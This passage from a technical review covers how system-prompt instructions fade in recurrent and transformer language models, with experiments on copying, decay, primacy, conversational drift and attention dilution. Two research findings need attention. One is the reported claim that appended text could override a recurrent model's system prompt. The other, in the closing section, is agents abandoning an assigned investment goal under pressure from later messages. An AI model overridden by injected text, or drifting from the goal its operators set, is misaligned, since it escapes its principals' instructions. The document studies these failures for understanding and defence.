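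Copying accuracy also depended on a token's position in the string. In smaller models, the delta-rule designs copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention did slightly better on the first 16. A system prompt comes first, so it would be in the part that a delta-rule model copies less accurately.

### What ordinary training leaves unused

A layer that can learn to copy thousands of tokens may still not do so in a language model. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained models a passage of ordinary text followed by its repetition, and measured how often the models correctly predicted the next token of the repetition. At 2,048 tokens, the full-attention model was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. Much of DeltaNet's score came from predicting tokens without copying them. At 4,096 tokens, it was right about half the time whether or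 not the passage had appeared before.

After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. Further training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384. Its state was the same size throughout, so the pretrained model's state was already large enough to hold the passage, but the model had not learned to use it that way. The specialised training also reduced DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting unseen text from 49.4% to 22.4%.

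Full attention also has limits when copying long passages. The pretrained version's accuracy fell to 33% when the passage and its copy together were longer than its training texts. After fine-tuning, it copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens but got only 3% of tokens right at 8,192, whereas DeltaNet's accuracy declined gradually.

In ordinary text, recurrent models do worse than full attention mainly on a small fraction of tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare pairs of neighbouring tokens that had already occurred in the same document, where a model can predict the second token by recalling the first occurrence. These made up 1.7% of tokens. On them, the recurrent models' prediction error was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than full attention's, while on all other tokens the difference was at most 0.04 nats in either direction.

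The recurrent models' deficit was largest, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when a rare token had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier and the same token came just before it both times. When a different token came before it the second time, the deficit was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. Full attention's main advantage is therefore in finding an exact earlier match and continuing from it. Following a standing rule seldom depends on this. Nothing in a pasted English document repeats the words that came before "in French", so the tests with the largest gaps are among those least like the running example.

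Since exact recall helps predict so few tokens, ordinary training does little to develop it in a recurrent model. Lindqvist and Orvieto strengthened the training signal for recall in two ways. They copied passages, which averaged 64 tokens, to later points in the same training text, and the copies made up about 10% of the total. They also gave up to five times the usual weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with a long context than with a short one.

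Applying both changes in the last fifth of training raised the recurrent models' average accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points on answering questions. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 30 to 32. Kimi Delta Attention trained this way from the start reached 48.9% accuracy on extraction, compared with 21% after ordinary training and 52.1% for an ordinarily trained full-attention model. On distant repeated pairs, all four recurrent designs outperformed that full-attention model. But full attention also improved with the new training, and it stayed ahead of every recurrent model trained the same way.

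The improvements also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one test, the models had to find a number hidden in a long text. After the combined training, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens fell from 72% to 4% with one wording, but rose from 62% to 88% when the prompt repeated the exact words that came before the number in the text. Instructions rarely come with a matching cue like this, so the improvements may not carry over to them.

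### Why writing can need more memory than answering

A recall test ends once the model answers, but a model following an instruction has to keep writing, and each token it writes changes its state. In *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) prove that continuing to write while updating the state can require more memory than answering questions about the future.

One example is an alarm whose rate depends on a hidden condition. The alarm sounds 10% of the time in one condition and 90% in the other, and the condition switches with probability 1/5 at each step. An observer can summarise the history in a single number, the estimated chance that the 90% condition holds. Even after rounding this number to one of 29 values, which takes five bits, the observer can estimate the probability of any future event to within about 10%, however far ahead the event is. The rounding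 errors do not build up, because each new observation reduces the effect of the earlier ones.

Generating a realistic sequence of future alarms is harder. At each step, the model uses a probability for the next alarm to draw an outcome, then updates its state with that outcome. A state with K settings provides at most K different probabilities, so most steps introduce a small error, and these errors add up over the sequence. Keeping the total error below ε for T steps takes on the order of log(T/ε) bits. Feng and Meng's constructions used 9 bits for 100 steps and 12 bits for 10,000, so the extra memory needed in this example is modest.

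The memory requirement also depends on how one counts errors. It no longer grows with length if each token has its own error allowance, as in ordinary measures of prediction quality. It also stops growing if the model can pick a hidden condition at random once, keep it in its state, and generate everything from it. A standard recurrent language model can't do this, because the prompt and the tokens it has written determine its state.

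People usually judge whether a model followed an instruction by its whole answer. If a model told not to use English has a 0.1% chance of slipping into it at each token, it will produce a 1,000-token answer without a slip only 37% of the time, even though its per-token success rate is 99.9%.

Feng and Meng found a much larger gap for information that has to be kept up to date. The number of 1s among the last 512 bits can be written in ten bits, but a model must store all 512 to keep that count exact for every possible sequence, because updating the count requires the value of each bit that drops out of the window. If a typical error of about 2.5 in the count is acceptable, the model needs at most 47 bits.

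Instructions differ in how much a model must remember to follow them. "Stop after 50 sentences" requires only a running count, while "at most ten of your last 50 sentences may be questions" requires the model to remember which of those sentences were questions. "Answer only in French" is easier than either because what the model must remember never changes.

### What the limits imply for instructions

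At 15 bits per token, a 30-token rule takes about 450 bits. At the rates Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, it would occupy roughly 1,000 numbers, less than 1% of one layer's state. The model can need even fewer bits to follow the rule than to recite it. For example, choosing one of 100 languages requires only seven bits. The length of the document that follows doesn't change these figures, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the document.

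The copying theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a recurrent model to lose a short rule. The model could still lose it if, for example, later tokens overwrite it or the model never learned to preserve it. The phone-book results show that such failures can occur far below the limit. They don't show how common these failures are for instructions, because none of these experiments tested whether a model kept following one.

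Capacity is a more serious constraint for long lists of rules. A hundred rules of 30 tokens each come to 3,000 tokens, which at 36 numbers per token would fill about four-fifths of one layer's state in Lindqvist and Orvieto's models. A 20,000-token policy manual would fill more than five such layers. Larger models have more room, but they also have to store the conversation, and ordinary training leaves much of the room unused. Zhang proves that repeatedly applying the same layers to a small state adds processing steps but no memory, so longer computation would not help by itself.

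The kind of rule matters as well as the length of the list. A set of conditional rules, such as "for refunds over £500, cite form R-17", works like a phone book. The model can't tell which entry it will need until the customer describes the problem, so it has to store all of them. If the customer's message came before the rules, a recurrent model could pick out the relevant rule as it read. It could do the same if it read the rules again after the message. A transformer can look up the rule after reading the message. This suggests that the order of rules and cases should affect a recurrent model more than a transformer, which would be straightforward to test.

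Requirements for exact wording should fail before requirements about general behaviour. A model with an imprecise memory of "answer only in French" is still likely to answer in French, but it could turn "R-17" into "R-71". Small errors also add up over a long string. In one of Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, Kimi Delta Attention had to retrieve a long random identifier from a 2,000-token text. Given the correct preceding tokens, it predicted 97% of the identifier's tokens correctly, but it reproduced the complete identifier only 38% of the time. Full attention reproduced it 74% of the time with the same prompt. A prescribed legal notice should be easier than a random identifier of the same length, because a model can guess much of its wording. Case numbers and unusual names are hard to guess.

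## How early text fades in recurrent models

A short rule takes up little of a recurrent model's state, so whether it lasts depends mostly on how later text affects it. Experiments on Mamba partly support the idea that early text fades steadily with distance, but in some of them the earliest items outlast later ones, and in others the model fails because old text fades too little.

### Exponential decay with distance

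Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, define a token's influence as how much a tiny change in it would change a later output. They prove that within one layer this influence falls at least exponentially with distance if every gate is below 1. If the largest gate value is A, n further tokens multiply an earlier token's trace by at most Aⁿ. The proof covers Mamba and many forms of linear attention, but not the delta rule.

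The theorem sets no minimum rate of decay, so a gate very close to 1 satisfies it while keeping an instruction nearly intact over 5,000 tokens. In Mamba models of several sizes, Wang and colleagues found that the influence of earlier text fell roughly exponentially with distance, both before and during training. They conclude that the preference for recent text comes from the models' design and not only from patterns in the training data.

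They also hid a false statement in long documents and asked two 7-billion-parameter models to retrieve it. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, hardly depended on where the statement was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did worse when the statement was near the beginning. This is weak evidence about architecture, because the two models were trained differently and Mamba-Codestral-7B specialises in code.

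In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used small models trained from scratch to classify photographs. Each model read an image as 1,024 pixels in order and named the object at the end. The researchers then replaced one row of 32 pixels with noise.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Noise in the first row | Noise in the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| H3, an earlier state-space model | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
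| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |

Noise in the last row reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The late noise probably overwrote or drowned out what the state already held. Mamba can't simply have forgotten the earlier pixels, since it was the most accurate model on clean images and the bottom row alone rarely identifies an object.

Wang and colleagues infer that an attacker could easily override a recurrent model's system prompt by adding text at the end of the input, and that further training may not fix this. They did not test either claim on language models. Their theorem does not establish the second claim, because training determines the gates and can bring them very close to 1.

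### Over-smoothing, the cost of slow decay

Adding layers can help a model use earlier text, because each layer can pass information on to the next. Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers and found that depth helped more with texts of 8,192 tokens than with texts of 2,048. But the benefit levelled off, and on the shorter texts, models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16.

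Their explanation is over-smoothing, in which the vectors for different tokens become so similar that later layers can barely distinguish them. A recurrent state resembles a running average. When the gates are close to 1, the average covers a long stretch of text, so the state changes little from one token to the next. Under certain conditions on the size of the writes to the state, the largest difference between any two states in a text of T tokens is at most (1 − a^(T−1)) times the largest difference between the inputs, where a is the smallest gate value. If no gate falls below 0.999, the states over 101 tokens differ by at most about a tenth as much as the inputs do. Smaller gate values keep the states distinct but make earlier text fade faster.

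A layer could have both slow and fast gates, but Wang and colleagues found that the largest and smallest gates differed by less than 0.5 in over 60% of Mamba's channels. Their remedy, polarization, fixes one gate in each channel at 1 and another at 0, and the model learns the rest. The number with gate 1 never decays, and the number with gate 0 reflects only the current token, which helps to keep tokens distinct. They tested polarization on associative recall.

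| Gates | Layers | Accuracy with 64 pairs | Accuracy with 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All learned | 2 | 98.4% | 36.0% |
| All learned | 4 | 99.2% | 33.5% |
| One fixed at 1 | 2 | 99.8% | 56.4% |
| One fixed at 0 | 4 | 99.7% | 52.2% |
| One at 1 and one at 0 | 2 | 99.2% | 54.7% |
| One at 1 and one at 0 | 4 | 99.9% | 81.6% |

With lists of 256 pairs, extra layers did not help the ordinary model but helped the polarized one a lot. These lists are short compared with a 5,000-token document. Later text can also interfere with a number that never decays, as in plain linear attention.

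Over-smoothing also occurs in transformers. In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) compared two transformers with Mamba and Mamba-2, all with about 2.7 billion parameters and trained on the same dataset. In most layers, the average cosine similarity between tokens was about 0.9 and 0.7 in the two transformers, and about 0.1 in Mamba and 0.3 in Mamba-2. Mamba's tokens became alike only in its later layers, where similarity rose to about 0.7, while the transformers' tokens became distinct again near the end. With random weights, one of the transformers already had very similar tokens and Mamba-2 did not, so Hoang and colleagues attribute smoothing in recurrent models mainly to training. Wang and colleagues had found that tokens lost their distinctness faster in Mamba than in a transformer, but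 they used a different measure, and the disagreement is unresolved.

Hoang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the relevant document or entry from the last token's vector in the final layer. As the context grew from 300 to 2,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 60.9% for the transformer Pythia and from 93.0% to 41.7% for Mamba. Both drops are partly due to longer contexts containing more candidates.

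### Why the first items can survive best

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list and lowest in the middle, so distance was not the only factor in recall. Psychologists call the advantage of early items primacy and that of late items recency.

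To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that barely decay. They multiplied each channel's gates over the whole list and selected the channels in which most of the numbers would keep at least 70% of their strength. These channels were few and clustered in certain layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most of these channels, they set the channels' gates to zero at the first statement, which sharply reduced recall of that statement. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. A smaller Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters gave similar results, although the effect was weaker on longer lists, where the model already recalled the first item poorly.

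This fits Wang and colleagues' theorem, since a few channels can decay slowly while most decay fast. Mamba-3 seems to have a similar mix. *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (2026) reports that some heads have a memory of less than two tokens, while others have much longer ones.

When Airlangga and colleagues put random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at every position, and it fell most for the latest statements. An instruction repeated at the end of a prompt would therefore benefit from being recent only until more text followed it.

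Recall of the middle statements was worse when every statement used the same verb. In separate tests, frequently repeated tokens led to smaller step sizes, which make the model forget more slowly but also store new tokens more weakly. Airlangga and colleagues suggest this could explain the worse recall.

Primacy can arise without training on human text. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained one-layer networks from scratch to read 64 to 256 random integers and then judge whether given integers had been on the list. S4, a predecessor of Mamba whose gates don't depend on the input, remembered the earliest integers best and did worst on the latest ones when asked about them immediately. An LSTM was about equally accurate at every position. During training, S4's step sizes became concentrated at small values, which preserve old content. That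 explains why early items lasted, but Morita could not explain why recent ones did worse. The task was too easy to test Mamba or a transformer, as both scored perfectly.

Released language models vary in which part of the text they favour. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers and three models with recurrent layers, one of which also uses attention over nearby text. Their prompts repeated one token among random ones, and they measured how strongly each model expected the tokens that had followed the earlier repetitions. Falcon-Mamba favoured early occurrences and Mistral, a transformer, favoured late ones. Gemma, another transformer, shifted from the middle towards the end as repetitions increased. No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the models with recurrent layers.

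Bajaj and colleagues also placed five three-token episodes 200 random tokens apart, then gave the first two tokens of one episode as a cue. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable than the other models, especially when the cued episode was close to the end. If memory simply faded with distance, the earliest episodes would have been the hardest.

The first token may have its own advantage. The output of a Mamba layer can be rewritten as a weighted sum of all its inputs, much like attention. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) computed these weights for Falcon-Mamba-7B in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* and found that they concentrated more on the first token in deeper layers. They also prove that, in an idealised Mamba, the vectors of nearly all other tokens converge with depth on the first token's direction or its opposite, which is a form of over-smoothing. This probably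 does little to help the model keep an instruction, because the first token is often a start marker or a single ordinary word.

The results on primacy are encouraging but limited for an instruction like "answer only in French". The rule comes first, and a model with slow channels could carry it through a document. But the longest lists Airlangga and colleagues tested had only about 500 tokens, a tenth of the distance in the running example, and their model had to recall a fact on cue, not follow a rule. If the pattern carries over to long system prompts, a rule in the middle, such as the tenth of twenty, would be at greater risk than the first, even though it is closer to the question.

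### What kinds of text the state loses

The position of text only partly determines whether a model retains it. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tested which content a pretrained Mamba keeps. They ran texts of 4 to 256 tokens through the model without changing its weights, then trained a second Mamba to reconstruct each text from the final state alone. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens to 66.6 at 256.

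The reconstructions were least accurate for numbers. In news text, they left out 50.8% of numbers with the smallest model and 22.7% with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Among names, those of organisations were left out most often, at 35.8% and 12.3%. Wrong numbers were seldom close to the originals. In one example, "42" became "57".

Scores at 256 tokens also differed between other kinds of text. With the smallest model, mathematical problems scored 41.6 and ordinary web text scored 69.7. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, and matching tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3. When a text was a single token repeated, the reconstruction usually contained the right token, but the count was wrong beyond four repetitions.

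Hossain and colleagues link these losses to how rare a token is. In a sample of Mamba's training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Mamba also lost more tokens from texts that it predicted less well. It therefore seems to keep familiar text better, so it should retain a common rule such as "answer only in French" more reliably than one that includes an unusual product name or a limit of 137 words.

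Some of the errors may have come from the second model failing to read information that was in the state. The paper is also inconsistent about position. According to its text, the model lost early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but according to the caption of the corresponding graph, there were more errors at later positions. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether early text is lost more often.

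### Models that do not learn to forget

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite failure. The researchers hid a five-digit passkey among repeated sentences such as "The grass is green" and asked Mamba-2 models for it. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, which the paper gives as the length of the training texts. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero even when the passkey was close to the end, which decay can't explain because the model had only just read it.

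The gate values suggest that the model retains too much. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads that Chen and colleagues plotted kept over 99.7% of the first token's trace after 8,000 tokens, which requires an average gate value of about 0.9999996. Trained models can apparently hold early text almost unchanged. But these heads also keep most of what comes later, and once the text exceeds the training length, some of their states take on extreme values.

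Chen and colleagues argue that training a model on texts that fit easily into its state does not teach it to forget. As they trained a Mamba-2 on 512-token texts, its retrieval within 512 tokens improved, while its retrieval from longer texts got worse. In a fully trained model, multiplying every gate by 0.9999 and weakening every write by a quarter improved predictions on long texts but made them somewhat worse on short ones.

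To learn to forget, the models needed training texts whose length grew in proportion to the size of the state. A line fitted to the results puts that length at about 62,000 tokens for the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has 12.9 million numbers. After further training on longer texts, that model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. The filler around the passkeys was so repetitive that the state had little else to store, so a varied document of that length would be a much harder test. RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, which have smaller states, broke down less severely than Mamba.

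Later work found a remedy that takes less compute. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes the breakdown to states that the model never encountered in training. Training usually starts every text from an empty state, so it covers only the states that the model can reach within one training text. Starting from states left by earlier text exposes the model to more of them. With 100 additional training steps of this kind, the official Mamba-2 models' predictions stayed stable up to 32,000 tokens. This result measures average prediction quality, which can stay good even if the model has lost an instruction from the beginning of the text.

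Tong and colleagues found that stronger gating at the start of training helped models handle lists longer than those they had trained on, but only when the questions were about recent items. Their transformer chose software tools well only when the list was no longer than those in training, while the Mamba models coped better with longer lists. Transformers as well as recurrent models can therefore break down beyond their training length.

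### Telling the causes of loss apart

A model that answers in English after 5,000 tokens may have lost the instruction to answer in French through gate decay, through interference, or because the text was longer than its training texts. The wrong answer alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The trade-off between decay and interference can be calculated for Tong and colleagues' simplified layer, which has a single gate value. The trace of an item Δ tokens back has strength e^(−Δ/τ), where a larger τ means slower decay. Other items add random noise, which in a long text levels off at about √(τ/2d) for keys of width d. With d = 128 and τ = 10, the noise is 0.20, and the trace falls to that level after 16 tokens. With τ = 100, the noise is 0.63, and the trace falls to that level after 47 tokens. With τ = 1,000, the noise is about 2, which exceeds even a fresh trace, whose strength is 1.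 So no constant gate value lets this layer recover items from far back.

The causes should respond differently to changes in the text, although nobody has run these comparisons on instructions.

| Cause | What happens in the state | What to expect in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Gate decay | The instruction's trace shrinks | Recent items survive, and early ones fade even when the filler is repetitive |
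| Interference | The trace remains but other content mixes with it | Varied filler does more damage than repetitive filler of the same length |
| Text beyond the training length | The state takes on values that the model did not meet in training | Even recent items fail once the text passes a certain length |

The third cause can involve either of the other two. In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) studied a 130-million-parameter Mamba trained to find passkeys in 2,000-token texts. On 16,000-token texts, the influence of early tokens collapsed before the end of the text. In the two layers with the longest reach, the total step size grew exponentially with text length, which made the decay far too strong. Chen and colleagues diagnosed the opposite problem.

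To fix this, Ben-Kish and colleagues dropped the tokens with the smallest step sizes before the long-range layers, which let the model find passkeys in much longer texts without retraining. This doesn't settle which diagnosis is right, because dropping a token stops it from decaying the old state or adding noise to it. Chen and colleagues instead shrank the step sizes in Mamba-2, and retrieval stayed near zero. Both diagnoses may be correct, since the two groups studied different versions of Mamba with different training.

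Why a model loses the French rule depends first on the length of its training texts. At 5,000 tokens, a model trained on 2,000-token texts could fail for any of the three reasons, and a short round of further training might help. If the training texts were much longer than 5,000 tokens, decay and interference are the more likely causes. Someone with access to the model could multiply together the gate values from the instruction to the question. A product near zero in every head would mean that decay had erased the direct trace. A product near 1 in some heads would suggest interference or a failure to use what the state still holds.

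## How a prompt loses influence in transformers

An instruction can lose its effect in a transformer even while its entries remain in the cache, because they share attention with a growing number of other entries and because later text can lead the model to behave differently.

### Drift over a conversation

To measure instruction drift, Li and colleagues gave two copies of the same chatbot their own system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the reply. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which influenced it only through the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its compliance still fell by about 10%.

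The prompt may lose influence because the model pays less attention to it. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention were spread evenly, the share would instead fall at every token, whoever wrote it. One proposed explanation, proved only for a simplified transformer, is that the model's own tokens resemble what is already in the context, while the other speaker's messages introduce new material.

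This shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. A more direct test is to raise the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. This improved compliance, but stronger settings lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam.

Newer models also drift from their instructions. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), compliance fell even when models had only one rule to follow, given in the first turn. When rules changed or accumulated at random points, performance dropped by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. Drift may eventually level off, as it did in the rewriting tasks and simulated user conversations of *Drift No More?* (2025).

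Li and colleagues blame the loss of influence on training, which mostly covered single replies, while users hold long conversations. *DIAL* (2026), which introduces a method for steering a model towards a chosen concept, partly supports this. After training on single replies, the steering score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. With the same architecture, it stayed above 1.3 throughout when half of the training examples also included earlier, unrelated turns. But a variant that received its cue only in the first turn, which more closely resembles an instruction given once, scored only 0.12 at turn ten despite the same training.

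### Measuring what remains of a prompt

Two prompts usually lead to different replies, so a later difference inside the model may come from the replies rather than from memory of the prompts. Xiang avoided this by following both prompts with the same human-written passage and comparing the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Any difference therefore had to come from the prompts. Some pairs of prompts differed in a single word, and others were paraphrases, translations between English and French, or unrelated sentences. The models were small Pythia and Qwen2.5 transformers with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages were 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long.

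The difference fell roughly as a power of distance, t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. With α = 0.6, doubling the distance removes about a third of the difference, and a tenfold increase removes about three-quarters. In untrained models with random weights, α was about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the difference shrink faster.

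Two unrelated prompts started further apart than two that differed in one word, but both differences shrank in the same proportion. The passage also affected how fast the prompt's influence faded. In the deep layers of the largest Pythia model, α dropped by 0.09 to 0.18 when Xiang shuffled the passage's sentences. This may be because coherent text contains more relevant recent material, which displaces the prompt, but Xiang did not test this.

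In a separate test, the models generated text freely, and a classifier predicted features of the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, it identified the prompt's language about 81% of the time for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, compared with 50% by chance. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. But when the same passage followed different prompts, the internal trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single word. The language evidently remained detectable in the freely generated text because the models' earlier output was still part of their input.

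These exponents may not apply to chatbots, because the models in the shared-passage tests had not been trained to follow instructions and the prompts were ordinary sentences rather than instructions.

### Dilution and relay

Xiang attributes the prompt's fading influence to dilution. If a token spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens receives a share of P/(P + t), which shrinks as the text grows.

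In the first layer, a token can get information from the prompt only by attending to it directly. From the second layer on, it can also attend to tokens between it and the prompt that already carry some of that information, which Xiang calls relay. For example, a token 5,000 positions after the French rule might get some information about the rule from a token only 100 positions after the rule.

Relay slows the fading, but only by a limited amount. Under even attention, the first layer leaves a difference of roughly P/t. The second layer averages the differences at all positions so far, which adds about (P/t)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), or roughly P ln t / t. Each further layer can contribute another factor of ln t. Xiang's theorem turns this into an upper bound for a transformer with L layers:

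difference after t tokens ≤ C · P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

C depends on the model's weights and depth. If the text in between is the same, the prompt's influence on the next token must fall towards zero, because t eventually outgrows any power of log t.

The theorem assumes that the match scores between queries and keys stay within fixed limits, which the normalisation steps in ordinary transformers guarantee. It also assumes that the vectors entering those steps never come too close to zero length. Xiang checked this on the test texts but could not prove it in general. The theorem does not cover linear attention or recurrent states, so it does not show how recurrent models forget.

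The theorem also places no useful limit on trained transformers at the lengths Xiang measured, because their attention is far from even. Full attention applies an exponential to match scores, so a token that scores 17 higher than another gets about 24 million times as much weight. In the first three layers of a trained Pythia model, the typical gap between the highest and lowest scores was 17 to 18. The bound must hold even if the prompt has the highest scores, so for a 50-token prompt it becomes informative only beyond about a billion tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7.

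The same arithmetic shows that a transformer can overcome dilution. For a 50-token prompt to get half the attention after 5,000 other tokens, each of its tokens needs 100 times the weight of each other token, which requires a score 4.6 higher. After a million other tokens, the score would have to be 9.9 higher. Trained heads produce larger gaps than this, so the prompt's influence depends on whether they have learned to give such scores to an instruction.

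In an untrained Pythia, relay accounted for 73–97% of the remaining difference at long distances in layers after the first, and it hardly faded in the deep layers. Within about the first billion training tokens, the relayed part began to fade too, and the prompt's influence fell faster. By the end of training, the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other, so their separate contributions are hard to interpret.

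The steady fading that Xiang found can be consistent with the flat attention that Li and colleagues saw within each reply, because a prompt's influence can fall while its share of attention stays flat. Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to influence, since trained models give much of their attention to tokens, such as the first one, that carry no information specific to the prompt. In a small preliminary run, the prompt's influence faded about as fast when the model had written the passage itself.

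### The cost of boosting attention to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus that grew with the logarithm of the distance to the prompt's match scores. At full strength, the bonus exactly cancels dilution under even attention. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows results for a late layer of the smallest Pythia model.

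| Bonus | Exponent α | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Half strength, on the prompt | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Full strength, on the prompt | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Full strength, on the text after the prompt | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The bonus on the prompt slowed the fading much more than the control did, which supports dilution as the cause. A bonus tuned separately for each head stopped the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140%. Part of this increase arose because the passages were unrelated to the prompts, so extra attention to the prompt left less for useful recent text.

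Xiang then tried the bonus on the instruction "answer only in French". A small instruction-trained Qwen model wrote 2,048 tokens entirely in French in 31% of samples without the bonus and 94% with it at half strength. A larger Qwen model improved from 84% to between 94% and 100%. However, the larger model also wrote about the instruction itself more often, doing so in the second half of 19% of its outputs without the bonus and 56–69% with it. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

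The larger model stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of conversations with a user who wrote in English. Two mild versions of the bonus raised this to 84% and 91%, but with only 32 conversations per setting, the improvement could be chance. A constant bonus worked about as well as one that grew with distance, so extra attention to the instruction seems to help whether or not it follows the dilution curve.

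### Power-law and exponential fading compared

Suppose the whole system prompt in the running example, including the French rule, is 50 tokens long. The table compares dilution and Xiang's power law with the recurrent traces left by a constant forget gate. In the power-law row, 100% is the difference 50 tokens after the prompt, and the curve is extended well beyond the lengths Xiang measured.

| Measure | After 500 tokens | After 5,000 tokens | After 50,000 tokens |
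|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's share under even attention | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Difference falling as t^(−0.6) | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Recurrent trace, gate 0.999 | 61% | 0.7% | practically none |
| Recurrent trace, gate 0.9999 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

Exponential decay reduces a prompt's influence by a fixed fraction with every token, while a power law reduces it by a fixed fraction each time the distance doubles. With a constant gate below 1, the prompt's influence therefore eventually falls below its share under even attention. This happens after about 4,500 tokens with a gate of 0.999 and about 73,000 with a gate of 0.9999, so for a 5,000-token document the gate value matters more than whether the decay is exponential or a power law.

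Real curves can also differ greatly from these, because a recurrent model can keep some gates very close to 1 and an attention head can give an instruction a much higher score than the surrounding text.

The percentages also measure different things. A 1% share of attention is the weight one token gives to entries that are still complete, so a later token with a better-matching query can use them at full strength. When a forget gate has shrunk a trace to 0.7%, only the shrunken version is available to later tokens from that state. Transformers therefore have an advantage when something in the text triggers a lookup, such as a direct question about the rule. The advantage is less certain for a standing rule like "answer only in French", which has to work without a reminder.

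The model follows an instruction as long as its push is stronger than any competing push, so compliance does not fall in proportion to either number. Suppose that at full strength the instruction pushes the model toward French by 10 units. If the document pushes it toward English by 2 units, the model will answer in French as long as more than 20% of the instruction's push remains. If the document's push is only 0.05 units, anything above 0.5% is enough. The same remaining influence can therefore be enough in one conversation but too little in another.

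Xiang tested only transformers, and Wang and colleagues used a different measure of influence when they found roughly exponential fading in Mamba. A fair comparison would apply Xiang's test to transformers and recurrent models trained on the same data.

### Goal drift in agents

Agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, can abandon a goal that is still in their context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received emails and news stories promoting a conflicting goal, such as profit, but no instruction to change goals. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how far each agent's investments departed from those it made without this pressure.

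When the prompt simply told the agents to maximise profit, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt, which called this their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore emissions, greatly reduced drift under the same later pressure.

The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the original goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

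Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift mostly fell well below its original level. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples. They infer that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The first test may also understate the effect of distance, since one repeated token probably competes less for attention than varied text.

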